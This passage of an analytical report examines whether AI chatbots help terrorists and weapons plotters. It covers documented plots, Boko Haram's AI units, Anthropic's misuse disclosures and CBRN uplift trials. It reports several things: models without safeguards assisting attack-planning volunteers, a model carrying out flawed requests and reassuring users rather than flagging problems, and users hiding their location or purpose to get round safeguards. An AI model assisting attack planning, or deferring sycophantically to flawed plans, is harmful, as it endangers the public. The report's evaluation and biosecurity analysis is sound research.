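Authorities did not always act quickly on what they found. In 1993 Canadian customs officers found a bag of white powder on Thomas Lavy, an American survivalist, and released him before anyone realized the powder was ricin. American authorities arrested him more than two years later, and he killed himself in jail. Luck also played a large part in detection. The SPLC considers William Krar, a Texas extremist with a cyanide device, and James Cummings highly skilled, and says the authorities discovered both only by accident. Krar's case began when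 a package of false identity papers went to the wrong address.

These examples probably make plotters as a group look more careless than they are, because those who told nobody their plans are the least likely to appear on any list. The base rates for biological plots have the same weakness.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

The anthrax letters of 2001 look very different from the other cases. Someone mailed them to American news organizations and two senators in September and October. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI closed its investigation in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the case against him.

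The FBI relied partly on genetic evidence linking the letters to material in Ivins's keeping. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed that evidence at the FBI's request and reported in 2011. Their committee found the genetic results consistent with a link but said the government had overstated their strength. It concluded that nobody could say definitively where the anthrax had come from based on the scientific evidence alone. The committee did not consider the rest of the FBI's case, such as Ivins's working hours and behavior, and gave no opinion on his guilt.

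Leitenberg accepts the official conclusion and calls the letters the "one outstanding exception" in 25 years of terrorism with these weapons. He complains that few analysts include them when they discuss terrorists. He blames the failures of Aum and al-Qaeda on their lack of a dangerous organism and competent staff. A career scientist in a leading laboratory already had both. He had gained his tacit knowledge over many years of working among colleagues, while Endo and Sufaat had to improvise.

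That is good evidence for the importance of professional skill, but it is a single case, and Ivins (if he was the sender) differed from the other plotters in more than skill. His job gave him legitimate access to the organism and a reason to handle it. He did not need to recruit anyone, manage a team or rely on someone else's account of the results. His aim may also have been achievable. Prosecutors suggested that he wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine he had spent much of his career on, and a national scare would have been enough for that. So the attack may have gone further than the others because the sender was an expert, because he had access, or because he attempted much less than R.I.S.E. or Aum did.

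Harris's case shows that training is not enough. He was also a microbiologist, and he obtained plague bacteria, but he harmed nobody and received 18 months' probation for fraud. In 1998 the FBI arrested him again after he boasted that he had enough anthrax to kill a city, but the material was a harmless vaccine. He is an imperfect counterexample because Tucker thinks he partly wanted to warn Americans about Iraq's biological weapons, and he may never have meant to attack anyone.

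Even if the FBI named the wrong man, the sender was probably a specialist, since no amateur is known to have produced anything comparable. But in that case we would not know where the sender trained, how long the work took, or whether anyone helped.

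## Attackers who have consulted AI chatbots

Nearly all the plotters described so far acted before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Sief Allah H. in Cologne, for example, got advice from contacts online. Since the release, a growing number of attackers and suspected plotters have asked chatbots for advice. Most of their plots involved ordinary weapons, but these cases are the best record of what attackers ask chatbots.

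### Plots in Europe and North America

In October 2026 the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, a study of plotters who had used chatbots. It covers violent plots since the start of 2025, mainly in Europe and North America, in which AI played some part in the preparations. It excludes the many extremists who use AI only to make or spread propaganda.

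The study reports that the institute has identified at least eleven plots, but it analyzes twelve. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because eleven is only a minimum, and "about a dozen" is accurate enough for any conclusion the data can support.

The evidence about a suspect's use of AI can be slight. ICCT begins with a teenager whom police in Montreal arrested in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege the teenager may have used AI in planning it, but most details of the case are still secret. Such an allegation could refer to weeks of detailed advice or to a couple of idle questions.

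A dozen plots in almost two years is a small number. *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the annual terrorism report of the EU police agency Europol, counts 45 attacks and 486 terrorism arrests in the European Union in 2025 alone. The two sources cover different places, periods and events, so their numbers can't be used to calculate a rate. But known AI cases are evidently a small minority of terrorism cases, either because few plotters use chatbots for planning or because investigators seldom discover or disclose such use.

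A separate database shows more clearly what kinds of help plotters wanted. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, found that plotters used AI to learn about subjects ranging from explosives to avoiding detection, to make pictures of the attack they had in mind, and to refine their tactics in conversation. Much of the learning was a search for facts, which a search engine can often supply too. Pictures might help someone think through a plan or might only feed a fantasy. Conversation about tactics comes closest to planning help, because the user can describe a situation and get advice fitted to it.

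Some people who consulted chatbots did go on to attack. The German broadcaster DW reports that a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, but a better manifesto doesn't make a stabbing more likely to succeed. The deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi that November is a more serious example. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a finding by the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. We don't know from this whether the bomb would have been different without ChatGPT.

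In an interview with DW, Dass, whose work on jihadist weapons programs was discussed earlier, compared chatbots to the "virtual planners" who used to guide lone attackers from conflict zones. The Cologne plotter's online contacts seem to have played much the same role. A human planner may have fought in a war and can push a hesitant recruit to attack, but finding one takes contacts and trust. Anyone can start a conversation with a chatbot, including people no terrorist group would help.

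### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account of an organized group's use of AI comes from northeast Nigeria, where the jihadist movement Boko Haram has fought the government for years. The movement has split into two rival factions, one aligned with the Islamic State. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge University, conducted 57 in-person interviews with 27 former members. MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) quotes her as saying that even after almost a decade of work on the case, she had to build a lot of trust to get people to talk.

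According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members of both factions said their groups had specialist AI units behind the front line. The units put questions to several companies' chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and trained others. Foreign jihadists came to teach selected commanders, and about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to a commander or the unit and received answers the same way.

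This arrangement lets an organization keep what it has learned when a member dies or leaves. It also means that a fighter who doubts an order has to tell the people who gave it before anyone can put the doubt to a chatbot. Aum's members often knew what was wrong with a plan but could not get their leaders to act on it, and an AI unit that reports to commanders would not necessarily have changed that.

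Some interviewees did claim that AI had improved the group's planning. One former fighter told Juelich that the group had once sent 200 men into battle and lost 60, and that AI had since taught it that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. Others described using AI after attacks to work out what had gone wrong. If these accounts are right, chatbots helped the group learn from its failures. But a group that has lost 60 men has a strong reason to change its tactics anyway, and the advantages of small, well-coordinated units are well known.

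The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* recounts how advice from AI also led to a disaster. One faction wanted its fighters to jump trenches on motorcycles, as in a film, and used AI to work out how. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The story comes from a former commander and is hard to check, but it fits a pattern from earlier cases. The faction chose its method first and then asked only how to carry it out, much as Sheela's circle in Oregon asked how to make voters ill. The trainers also seem to have continued after the first deaths, which were reason enough to stop, whatever the AI had advised.

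According to HSToday, Juelich's interview study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and she doesn't claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. The former members she interviewed believed it had given them stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks. But they were relying on memory, and because the factions restricted access to the tools, some may have been repeating what they had heard from others. People who have left a group may also exaggerate its abilities, or credit a machine to play down their own part.

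Even if the group did fight better, AI may not have been the cause. Juelich thinks the group learned about AI through the same channels that jihadist groups have long used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics. The foreign trainers who taught commanders to use chatbots could have taught them other things on the same visit, and a former member of the group would have trouble telling which lesson had improved its fighting.

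Accounts also differ on when the interviews took place. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, says she held them in summer 2025 and early 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024. Her own account is the better source, and the journal's dates may be those of the training sessions, some of which took place in those years. Either way, the former members described models and safeguards older than those in use now.

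The group's use of AI was conventional and did not involve chemical or biological weapons. Some former members said it had considered weapons that could kill many people, and Juelich takes this as a warning that terrorists may seek AI help with them. An armed group with plenty of fighters and explosives can use a planning adviser in many ways before it needs help with biological weapons.

### Trained scientists in Anthropic's report

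The best public evidence about biology comes from Anthropic's records of its own users. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and says it does not claim that they intended harm. None of the five resembles the amateur with a grudge whom people usually imagine asking a chatbot about germs. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries. All five were in places where the company doesn't offer its service, and they or their suppliers had hidden this, but a scientist might do that simply to get a good research tool.

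The work in all five cases had a possible peaceful use. Two involved changes to viruses, one mosquito-borne and the other bird flu, that could help scientists prepare for natural outbreaks but could also make the viruses more dangerous. A third was a grant application to study how poxviruses resist the immune system, with the explicit aim of weakening a virus. The other two involved venoms and toxins, largely in a search for new medicines. In one of these, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports for a national program. That looks suspicious, although scientists also do this to protect unpublished work.

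Intent may be impossible to establish even from the full conversations. Anthropic points to the Soviet biological weapons program, in which most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the program's purpose. Such a scientist could be honest with a chatbot and still be working on a weapon, while someone working on a vaccine might sound evasive.

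The amount of help varied a great deal. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used some of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mainly clerical, although it included help with designing the study. In the poxvirus case, a much stronger model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the design of the experiments and what to do if they failed.

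The poxvirus case is the clearest example on record of AI doing the planning for a sensitive biological project, since a grant application is a plan. The AI saved time, but it is not known whether the plan was better than one the scientist would have written alone, or whether anyone funded it or carried it out. Good grant applications are common in science, and many of the projects they describe fail in the laboratory.

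Trained users could gain either more or less from such help than novices do. A specialist can spot a wrong answer, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks a beginner cannot do, and already has a laboratory and the tacit knowledge to use it. Because specialists already do the technical work well, better decisions would raise their chance of success by many more percentage points than a novice's. But a specialist may also decide well without help, which leaves less to improve. The five cases don't settle this, because nobody knows how the projects would have gone without Claude.

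Anthropic says the cases are evidence that states of concern are doing research with possible military uses and want American models for it, not that Claude is making a biological attack imminent. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in such states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check these judgements without the names or the conversations. Anthropic also concludes that developers should offer their most advanced biology tools only to users they have vetted, and it has an interest in that conclusion because it sells such tools. The conclusion may still be right, but Anthropic's interest in it is a reason to want similar disclosures from other companies.

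### Whether the advice improved results

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who used a model with people who used other tools, but records of real use cover only the first group. The records can show that Boko Haram consulted chatbots about its attacks, but not how those attacks would have turned out without the chatbots. Controlled trials can make that comparison, but they use volunteers rather than terrorists.

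Anthropic found that a group of engineers in northern Yemen had used Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software for rockets. They test-fired a rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours they asked Claude to help find out why. The group was much quicker to look for the cause than Aum had been with its biological weapons, but it is unclear from such records whether its engineers would have done so without AI. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever put a working weapon into service.

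Some analysts are willing to draw firmer conclusions. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three factors:

*expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity*

AI planning help will probably increase the number of attempted attacks and their chance of success, because more people will feel able to try and their plans will be better. Its effect on severity is less certain, since AI does little to remove the physical obstacles to carrying out an attack. Confidence in these judgments is moderate, partly because documented plots provide some evidence.

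The plots support the first factor better than the second, the success rate. A patient adviser plausibly encourages some people to attempt what they would otherwise have dropped, although that too is hard to show from police files. The files record a lot of chatbot use but very little measured effect on the success rate. Kempkey and colleagues also warn that their estimates cover only the direction of a change, not its size, so even if they are right, the effect could be tiny.

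*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that European security services saw the terrorist threat as persistent but not fundamentally changed. If chatbots had made plotters much more effective, these services should have been among the first to notice. But most of the reports came out in 2025, when few AI-assisted plots had come to light, and because terrorist attacks are rare, a small increase in plotters' effectiveness would hardly show up in a national threat assessment.

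The known cases are also a poor sample of all the people who have asked a chatbot for help with an attack. They mostly involve people who were caught, or who attacked and left a phone or laptop for detectives to search. Suppose 100 plotters consult a chatbot, and 10 carry out an attack while the other 90 fail or give up. Police search the devices of all 10 attackers but find out about only 10 of the others. A researcher would then count 20 cases, half ending in an attack, although the true rate was one in ten.

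The error can also run the other way. As with the earlier small plots, careful people are the least likely to be found out, so the record may be full of careless plotters who failed despite good advice. Both distortions are probably present, and we can't tell from the cases alone which is larger. Comparing these plotters with a group who used no AI would not solve the problem unless the police were equally likely to catch both groups. They may not be, because a conversation with a chatbot can itself lead to an arrest.

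### How conversations expose plotters

On October 18, 2026, police in Sydney arrested a 29-year-old man after Interpol flagged his conversations with Claude. He had allegedly told the chatbot he was going to shoot children at a childcare center near his home (Singh, 2026, *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans*). Prosecutors said they knew what was in his mind from what he had typed, and warned of a catastrophe if the court released him.

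His lawyer said he did not mean the words, and described them as an outburst from a man under stress who had been trying to get the chatbot's help with an ear infection. He was charged with using a communications service to menace, harass or offend, which is much less serious than planning an attack. The court kept him in custody for a mental health assessment, and he has not been convicted. He may have intended to kill before the chatbot exposed him, or he may only have been venting.

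In the earlier cases, a wife, a friend or a former roommate usually exposed the plotter. Someone who confides only in a chatbot can also be exposed, because the company that runs it may pass conversations to the police in certain emergencies. But the company often has only the text to go on, without a wife's knowledge of whether her husband owns a gun or how he behaves when he is angry, and many people write violent things they don't mean.

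Because real plotters are rare, even a very accurate warning system would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 10 of whom are planning an attack, and its system catches all 10 while wrongly flagging only one in 10,000 of the rest. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms, or roughly 100 for each real plotter. The police would need to investigate every flagged user to find the plotters. That may well be worthwhile for a threat as specific as the one in Sydney, but investigating every user who expresses vague anger would soon overwhelm the police.

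Conversations with chatbots can also reveal work that governments would otherwise struggle to see. Investigators usually piece together foreign weapons programs from recovered hardware and public sources, but Anthropic learned of the Yemeni rocket test because the engineers asked its model about it. Exposure did not necessarily stop the work. The engineers had already built simulation software that did not depend on Claude by the time Anthropic banned their accounts. In the mosquito-borne virus case, the people supplying scientists with access returned within days of a ban.

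Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to make attacks easier to plan but also to strengthen the tools for preventing them. Nobody has measured which effect is greater. The risk of exposure may also make the advice worse, because cautious plotters will try to hide their purpose, as the Yemeni engineers hid from Claude what their software was for. A chatbot that doesn't know a project's purpose can still correct the details, but it can't warn that the whole plan is a mistake.

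## Experiments on whether AI improves attack plans

Controlled trials can supply the comparison that police files and company records lack. Researchers ask volunteers to plan an imaginary attack. Some volunteers get an AI model, and the rest get only the internet. Experts then grade the plans without knowing who had the model. If the researchers assign volunteers at random and the groups are large enough, the difference in grades estimates how much the model improves planning.

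Hiding the source of each plan keeps the graders' opinions about AI from affecting the marks. But graders who can spot a missing step in a written plan still can't tell from it whether the people it depends on would do their part.

### Early trials

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published an early trial of this kind in 2024. As Gupta and colleagues summarize it, 15 small teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the model had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. A trial with 15 teams could detect only a very large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

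OpenAI ran a bigger trial the same year, with 50 experts and 50 students. It found at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had measured.

The first clear improvement appeared in a trial described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. According to Gupta and colleagues, the Claude Opus 4 group scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and the Claude Sonnet 4 group 1.70 times as high. Each group had only eight to ten people.

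This kind of score adds up marks for many steps, so a plan could score two and a half times as high as another and still fail because of one mistake. The graders therefore also counted critical failures, which are errors serious enough to make a plan fail. Anthropic reports that plans written with Claude had substantially fewer of them. This is better evidence of uplift than the scores are, but a plan with even one critical failure would still not succeed.

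Anthropic presents the trial as an update to RAND's and attributes the change to better models. That attribution is probably right, though the two trials used different participants and graders. The company calls such trials imperfect proxies because a written plan leaves out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

### Amazon's study

Gupta and colleagues ran a far larger study on a model Amazon had not yet released. They invited more than 7,000 people and reported 527 usable participants, although the group sizes they list add up to 531. Each participant planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. For the first three types, participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. The researchers excluded complete beginners because they thought beginners could not act on a model's advice, and experts because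 they thought experts would not need it.

Each field had three groups. The first wrote a plan with only a search engine, then revised it with the model in a second session. The second had only a search engine and no second session. The third had the model from the start.

With this design, the researchers measure planning uplift in two ways. They compare the third group's plans with the first drafts of the other two to see how much the model helps people write a new plan, which they call generative uplift. They compare the first group's drafts with its revisions to see how much the model helps people improve an old plan, which they call revisionist uplift. Revision is worth measuring separately because a group like Aum already had plans and needed to see what was wrong with them.

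The revision measure may overstate how much AI helped, because the first group spent four extra hours on its plans and no group spent those hours revising without the model. Most people who reread a first draft find something to fix, even without AI.

At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or crime graded each plan. They scored each stage separately and then estimated the chance that the whole plan would work. The staff who supervised the sessions deleted remarks that would have revealed the use of a model, such as "the LLM told me."

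To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large. It also had to be at least 10 percent of the scale's range, which is 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The researchers required the improvement to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter, for new plans and for revised ones. With enough participants, even a gain of 2 points can be significant, but a plan with a 42 percent chance of success is hardly more dangerous than one with 40 percent. A gain of 15 points among a handful of people is large enough but may be luck.

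The first test was stricter still because the study had so many measures. Someone who tests 20 useless remedies at the usual 5 percent level can expect one to look effective by chance. These rules guard well against false alarms but make real effects easier to miss, so a field that failed the tests may still have had some uplift.

| Field | Material uplift | Model's instruction rated expert-level or better |
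|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% |
| Biological | No | 19% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% |

Only the radiological field showed material uplift, and that result is less firm than it looks. The rule for material uplift required an improvement in both new and revised plans, but Gupta and colleagues mention a significant improvement only in the technical side of new plans when they discuss the radiological results. They describe the field as "slightly above" the threshold in a summary table.

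For chemical plans, the model improved the practical side of revised plans by almost enough to count, but it did not improve the science. In at least one field, the model had significant but opposite effects on new and revised plans, so a study that measured only one of the two would have missed the difference.

Experts rated the model's teaching as expert-level in more than two-thirds of the chemical cases, but the people it taught did not produce materially better plans than people with a search engine. Good teaching adds little if people could have found the same information themselves or have no time to use it.

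The estimates of success also depended heavily on which experts made them. On average, the technical experts gave the biological plans written with the model a 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties, while the terrorism and crime specialists gave them 19.6 percent. The researchers compared the lower figure with a 4 percent threshold based on the historical record of plots, and the plans fell below it. The higher figure would have put them well above it. The lower figure is the more sensible choice because a plan has to work both scientifically and practically, but the sevenfold gap between two panels reading the same plans is a reason not to rely on either.

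These results are from before Amazon added training aimed at the radiological weakness and updated the model's content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model stayed below the thresholds when they retested it after those changes. The study is therefore evidence of what a model of this kind can do without those protections, and doesn't show what the public could get from it.

### Experts on the model's judgement

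Amazon's grades show whether plans improved but give little information about how the model went wrong. Experts who work with a model for hours can describe its mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports on more than a dozen such experts. Anthropic had decided to offer this model only to selected partners, largely because of its hacking ability. For the biological tests, Anthropic used an earlier version without safeguards.

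The experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning the model gave specific information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparing it to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. They praised its command of the literature, saying it could do weeks of reading across several fields in one session.

The experts thought much less of the model's strategic judgement. It could not reliably tell a promising idea from an implausible one, and it tended to propose elaborate designs over simple ones. It stated guesses as confidently as established facts. When a user started from a false assumption, the model was more likely to build on the assumption than to point it out. One expert said some of its technical suggestions "would actually guarantee failure."

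Several experts independently noticed that the model seemed to help most where the user knew least. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people struggle to recognize mistakes outside their own field. Joyu had much the same problem when he looked at Endo's results through a microscope.

Anthropic also ran what it calls a catastrophic biology scenario trial. Ten biologists with doctoral training but no background in weapons had up to 16 hours with the model to produce a detailed plan, and outside experts graded the results. The graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In some cases a participant proposed a concept that could not work and the model filled in the details without flagging the problem, whereas Takizawa had told Murai that his equipment would burn.

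This trial reveals more about planning than Amazon's larger one because the participants brought their own ideas, some of them bad. It measured the quality of the plans, but Anthropic describes no group that worked without the model, so the only evidence of how much the model helped is the graders' opinion. Specialists in the field consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities people already have but cannot yet replace expertise.

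Another trial in the same document tested a narrower skill. Biologists wrote a complete procedure for a laboratory task that Anthropic had chosen, and graders checked each procedure for 18 possible critical failures. Biologists using Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, averaged 6.6 failures, and those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. The best procedure had two. Five attempts by AI agents working without people averaged 4.0, so the biologists seem to have added little.

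Since a single critical failure ruins the procedure, all of them would have failed. But a falling average can matter more than it seems to. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent of each other, and people made *m* of them on average, the chance of making none would be

*P(no critical failure) = (1 − m/18)^18*

An average of 6.6 mistakes gives about a 0.03 percent chance of a flawless procedure, and an average of 4.3 gives about 0.7 percent. The chance is 27 times higher, but the procedure would still almost certainly fail. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable, and at 1.8 the chance would be 15 percent. The assumptions are crude, because some mistakes are harder to avoid than others and a careful person avoids many at once. Even so, the formula shows how steady progress on single errors could make little practical difference for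 years and then suddenly make a large one. Someone would also still have to carry out the flawless procedure, which Anthropic notes is difficult even for experts.

### Later models and the higher threshold

Anthropic's safety case depends partly on the model's poor judgement. The company places its recent leading models above the lower of its two chemical and biological thresholds but below the higher one, which concerns help with novel weapons. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not give that kind of help and called the risk low, with substantial uncertainty. In April, it gave weak strategic judgement as one of the main reasons why Mythos Preview was also below the higher threshold. This argument rests on the model's inability to plan well, since its extensive knowledge of biology is not in dispute.

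Anthropic narrowed the higher threshold that spring. In April it covered any model that could "significantly help" a team with some resources and expert backing to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that, read literally, this already described many models, because they make almost any scientist more productive. By June, the threshold covered models that can substitute for the scarce specialists such a project would need. The new wording is clearer, but outsiders find it harder to tell how much safety margin is left when a company rewrites a threshold that its models are approaching.

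The June assessment covered Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic called the decision much less clear than before. It repeated the catastrophic scenario trial, this time with five teams, each consisting of a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. All five plans had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model often identified a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway. It also failed to account for how errors add up over a project with many steps, and its first plans were so optimistic that reviewers repeatedly made it revise them.

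The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without such a specialist produced better plans than every team with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

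Six teams are too few to support a firm conclusion, but their results differed sharply from those for the attack plans. In the crop exercise, Anthropic had given the teams a sensible problem, and the model could make up for much of what the generalists didn't know. Teams in the scenario trials had to find a workable idea themselves, and the model did little to help them recognize when they hadn't found one. This is a plausible explanation for the different results, but the two kinds of exercise also differed in other ways.

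By September the findings were more mixed. Reviewers told Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.1 was very strong at high-level tasks, including choosing a scenario and working out logistics. But the company again listed poor strategic judgement among its reasons for placing the model below the higher threshold. Both findings can be true, because a model may be good at producing sensible-looking options but bad at noticing that the chosen one won't work. Some of Anthropic's science fellows, who were new to such tests, said the model did push back on weak ideas, but that they needed their own expertise to ask it useful questions.

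Mythos 5.1 tended to reassure users that practical obstacles were not a problem, but it readily changed the plan when a user objected. Users who knew how to challenge it therefore caught more of its errors, while others left them in their plans. A group like Aum, whose members learned not to contradict their leader, would have struggled to get good advice from such a model.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the two latest models on November 9. They are the same underlying model, but Fable, the version open to everyone, has strong safeguards on biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the new system card's finding of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment," such as a habit of citing only loosely relevant studies and overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. The exercises behind this finding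 seem to have had peaceful aims. No team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model is still below the higher threshold but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put the model above it. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around these models' weaknesses, and he is not convinced that the current tests would show this in advance. His doubt is reasonable because the judgement depends on very few people. For example, only three chemists rated Mythos 5.1. Two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

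### Planning compared with laboratory work

All of these trials ended with a written document, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work itself. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory trying to complete five tasks that model the steps of making a virus. All had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of the time, without safety filters. Their only training was in safety and how to use a language model.

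The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is too small to mean anything. The organizers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

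People with AI did somewhat better on other measures. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On one task, growing cells, they succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Participants could try again as often as they liked, so this is the closest any of these trials came to testing whether AI helps people learn from failure.

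The models were less useful when participants had to decide what they needed. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often suggested the wrong ones. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less confident that the models were useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

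YouTube's popularity fits the idea that people learn tacit knowledge better by watching than by reading. Other results suggest that tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than many experts think, at least for basic work. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the organizers had expected. In Anthropic's 2024 pilot study of eight people, everyone also did surprisingly well at simple laboratory tasks, with or without Claude. Participants in the larger trial had much more trouble with the later tasks.

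Results were quite different for tasks done at a computer. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. (The 4.16 given earlier is evidently an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI.) The one exception was a long-form virology test, on which people with AI scored 0.534 and people without it 0.582, a difference too small to matter. A single test proves little, but AI that helps with many short questions may not help with one long task.

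Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case. The models they tested are well over a year old, and people are getting better at using such tools. The trial also left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory, and it divided the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to coordinate a whole project. It mostly measured hands-on work, like the carpentry in the earlier boatbuilding example.

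### What the organizers decided in advance

In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues told each participant which kind of weapon, agent and target to plan for, and how much money they could spend. The researchers' own outline of an attack begins with the first three of these choices, so the study could not test some of the decisions that past groups made worst. Asahara, for example, took up botulinum toxin because Murai had called it the strongest poison. Participants could not have made that mistake, so the study could not show whether the model would help them avoid it.

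The researchers did this so that graders could compare the plans fairly. If everyone had planned a different attack, a difference between groups might have reflected the choice of target as much as the help of a model. Other organizers fixed less of the task, but this usually made the comparison somewhat weaker.

| Trial | Decided by the organizers | Left to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, Amazon | Kind of weapon, agent, target and budget | The rest of the plan |
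| Anthropic's procedure trial, April 2026 | The laboratory task | How to write the procedure |
| Anthropic's scenario trials, April and June 2026 | A catastrophic aim | The basic idea, apparently including the agent |
| Hong and colleagues | The laboratory tasks | Methods and materials |

The best evidence about how well models help people choose comes from the two scenario trials, which involved ten individuals and five teams and left the early choices open. Anthropic does not describe an internet-only group in either trial, so they can't show how much difference the model made. The largest and most careful comparison does not cover the early choices.

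Even there, the organizers chose the aim, so no participant in any of these trials had to ask whether an attack would achieve what the attacker wanted. The Rajneeshees most needed to ask that question. The trials also left out most of what makes a project hard to manage, such as hiring a chemist, giving a leader bad news or deciding whether to believe a colleague who says his product works.

The sessions were also short. Amazon's participants had six hours to write a plan and another four to revise it, and Anthropic's had up to two days. Aum worked on its weapons for five years. A short session probably makes a model look more useful than it would be over a long project, because the model can summarize in minutes what a person with a search engine might find in a few weeks. But over several months a plotter could bring each new failure back to the model, as the Yemeni rocket engineers did,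 and a short trial can't measure how much that helps. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

The volunteers had no wish to hurt anyone. Gupta and colleagues gave theirs a profile of an imaginary attacker to help them see his point of view, but a profile can't give someone a real attacker's hatred or beliefs. Volunteers will usually drop an idea when a model gives good reasons against it, while a believer may look for a model whose answers support it. A real plotter might also work harder than a volunteer, and would have to hide his purpose from the police and keep it out of his prompts. The trials used models without their usual safeguards, so participants could ask openly for what they wanted.

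Amazon's limits on education also excluded people with scientific training, another group that matters. Endo, Tsuchiya and Rauf would all have been too qualified to take part, as would the sender of the anthrax letters, if the sender was a specialist. Gupta and colleagues argue that such people are dangerous without AI, so including them would show little about what a model adds. This argument is sound for a gifted chemist like Tsuchiya but weaker for Endo and Rauf, who failed despite their training.

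Finally, nobody carried out any of the plans. Gupta and colleagues accept this limit as unavoidable, because no ethical researcher could test an attack plan in the real world. Their graders had to imagine how each plan would go. They scored each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, so only the ratings of whole plans could reflect how small errors compound, which is one of the things reviewers said Mythos 5 overlooked.

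Planning trials also haven't tested how volunteers with an AI model respond to failure, because nobody carries out the plans. Aum's leaders made some of their worst decisions after dozens of releases had hurt no one, when they had to work out what had gone wrong and whether to continue.

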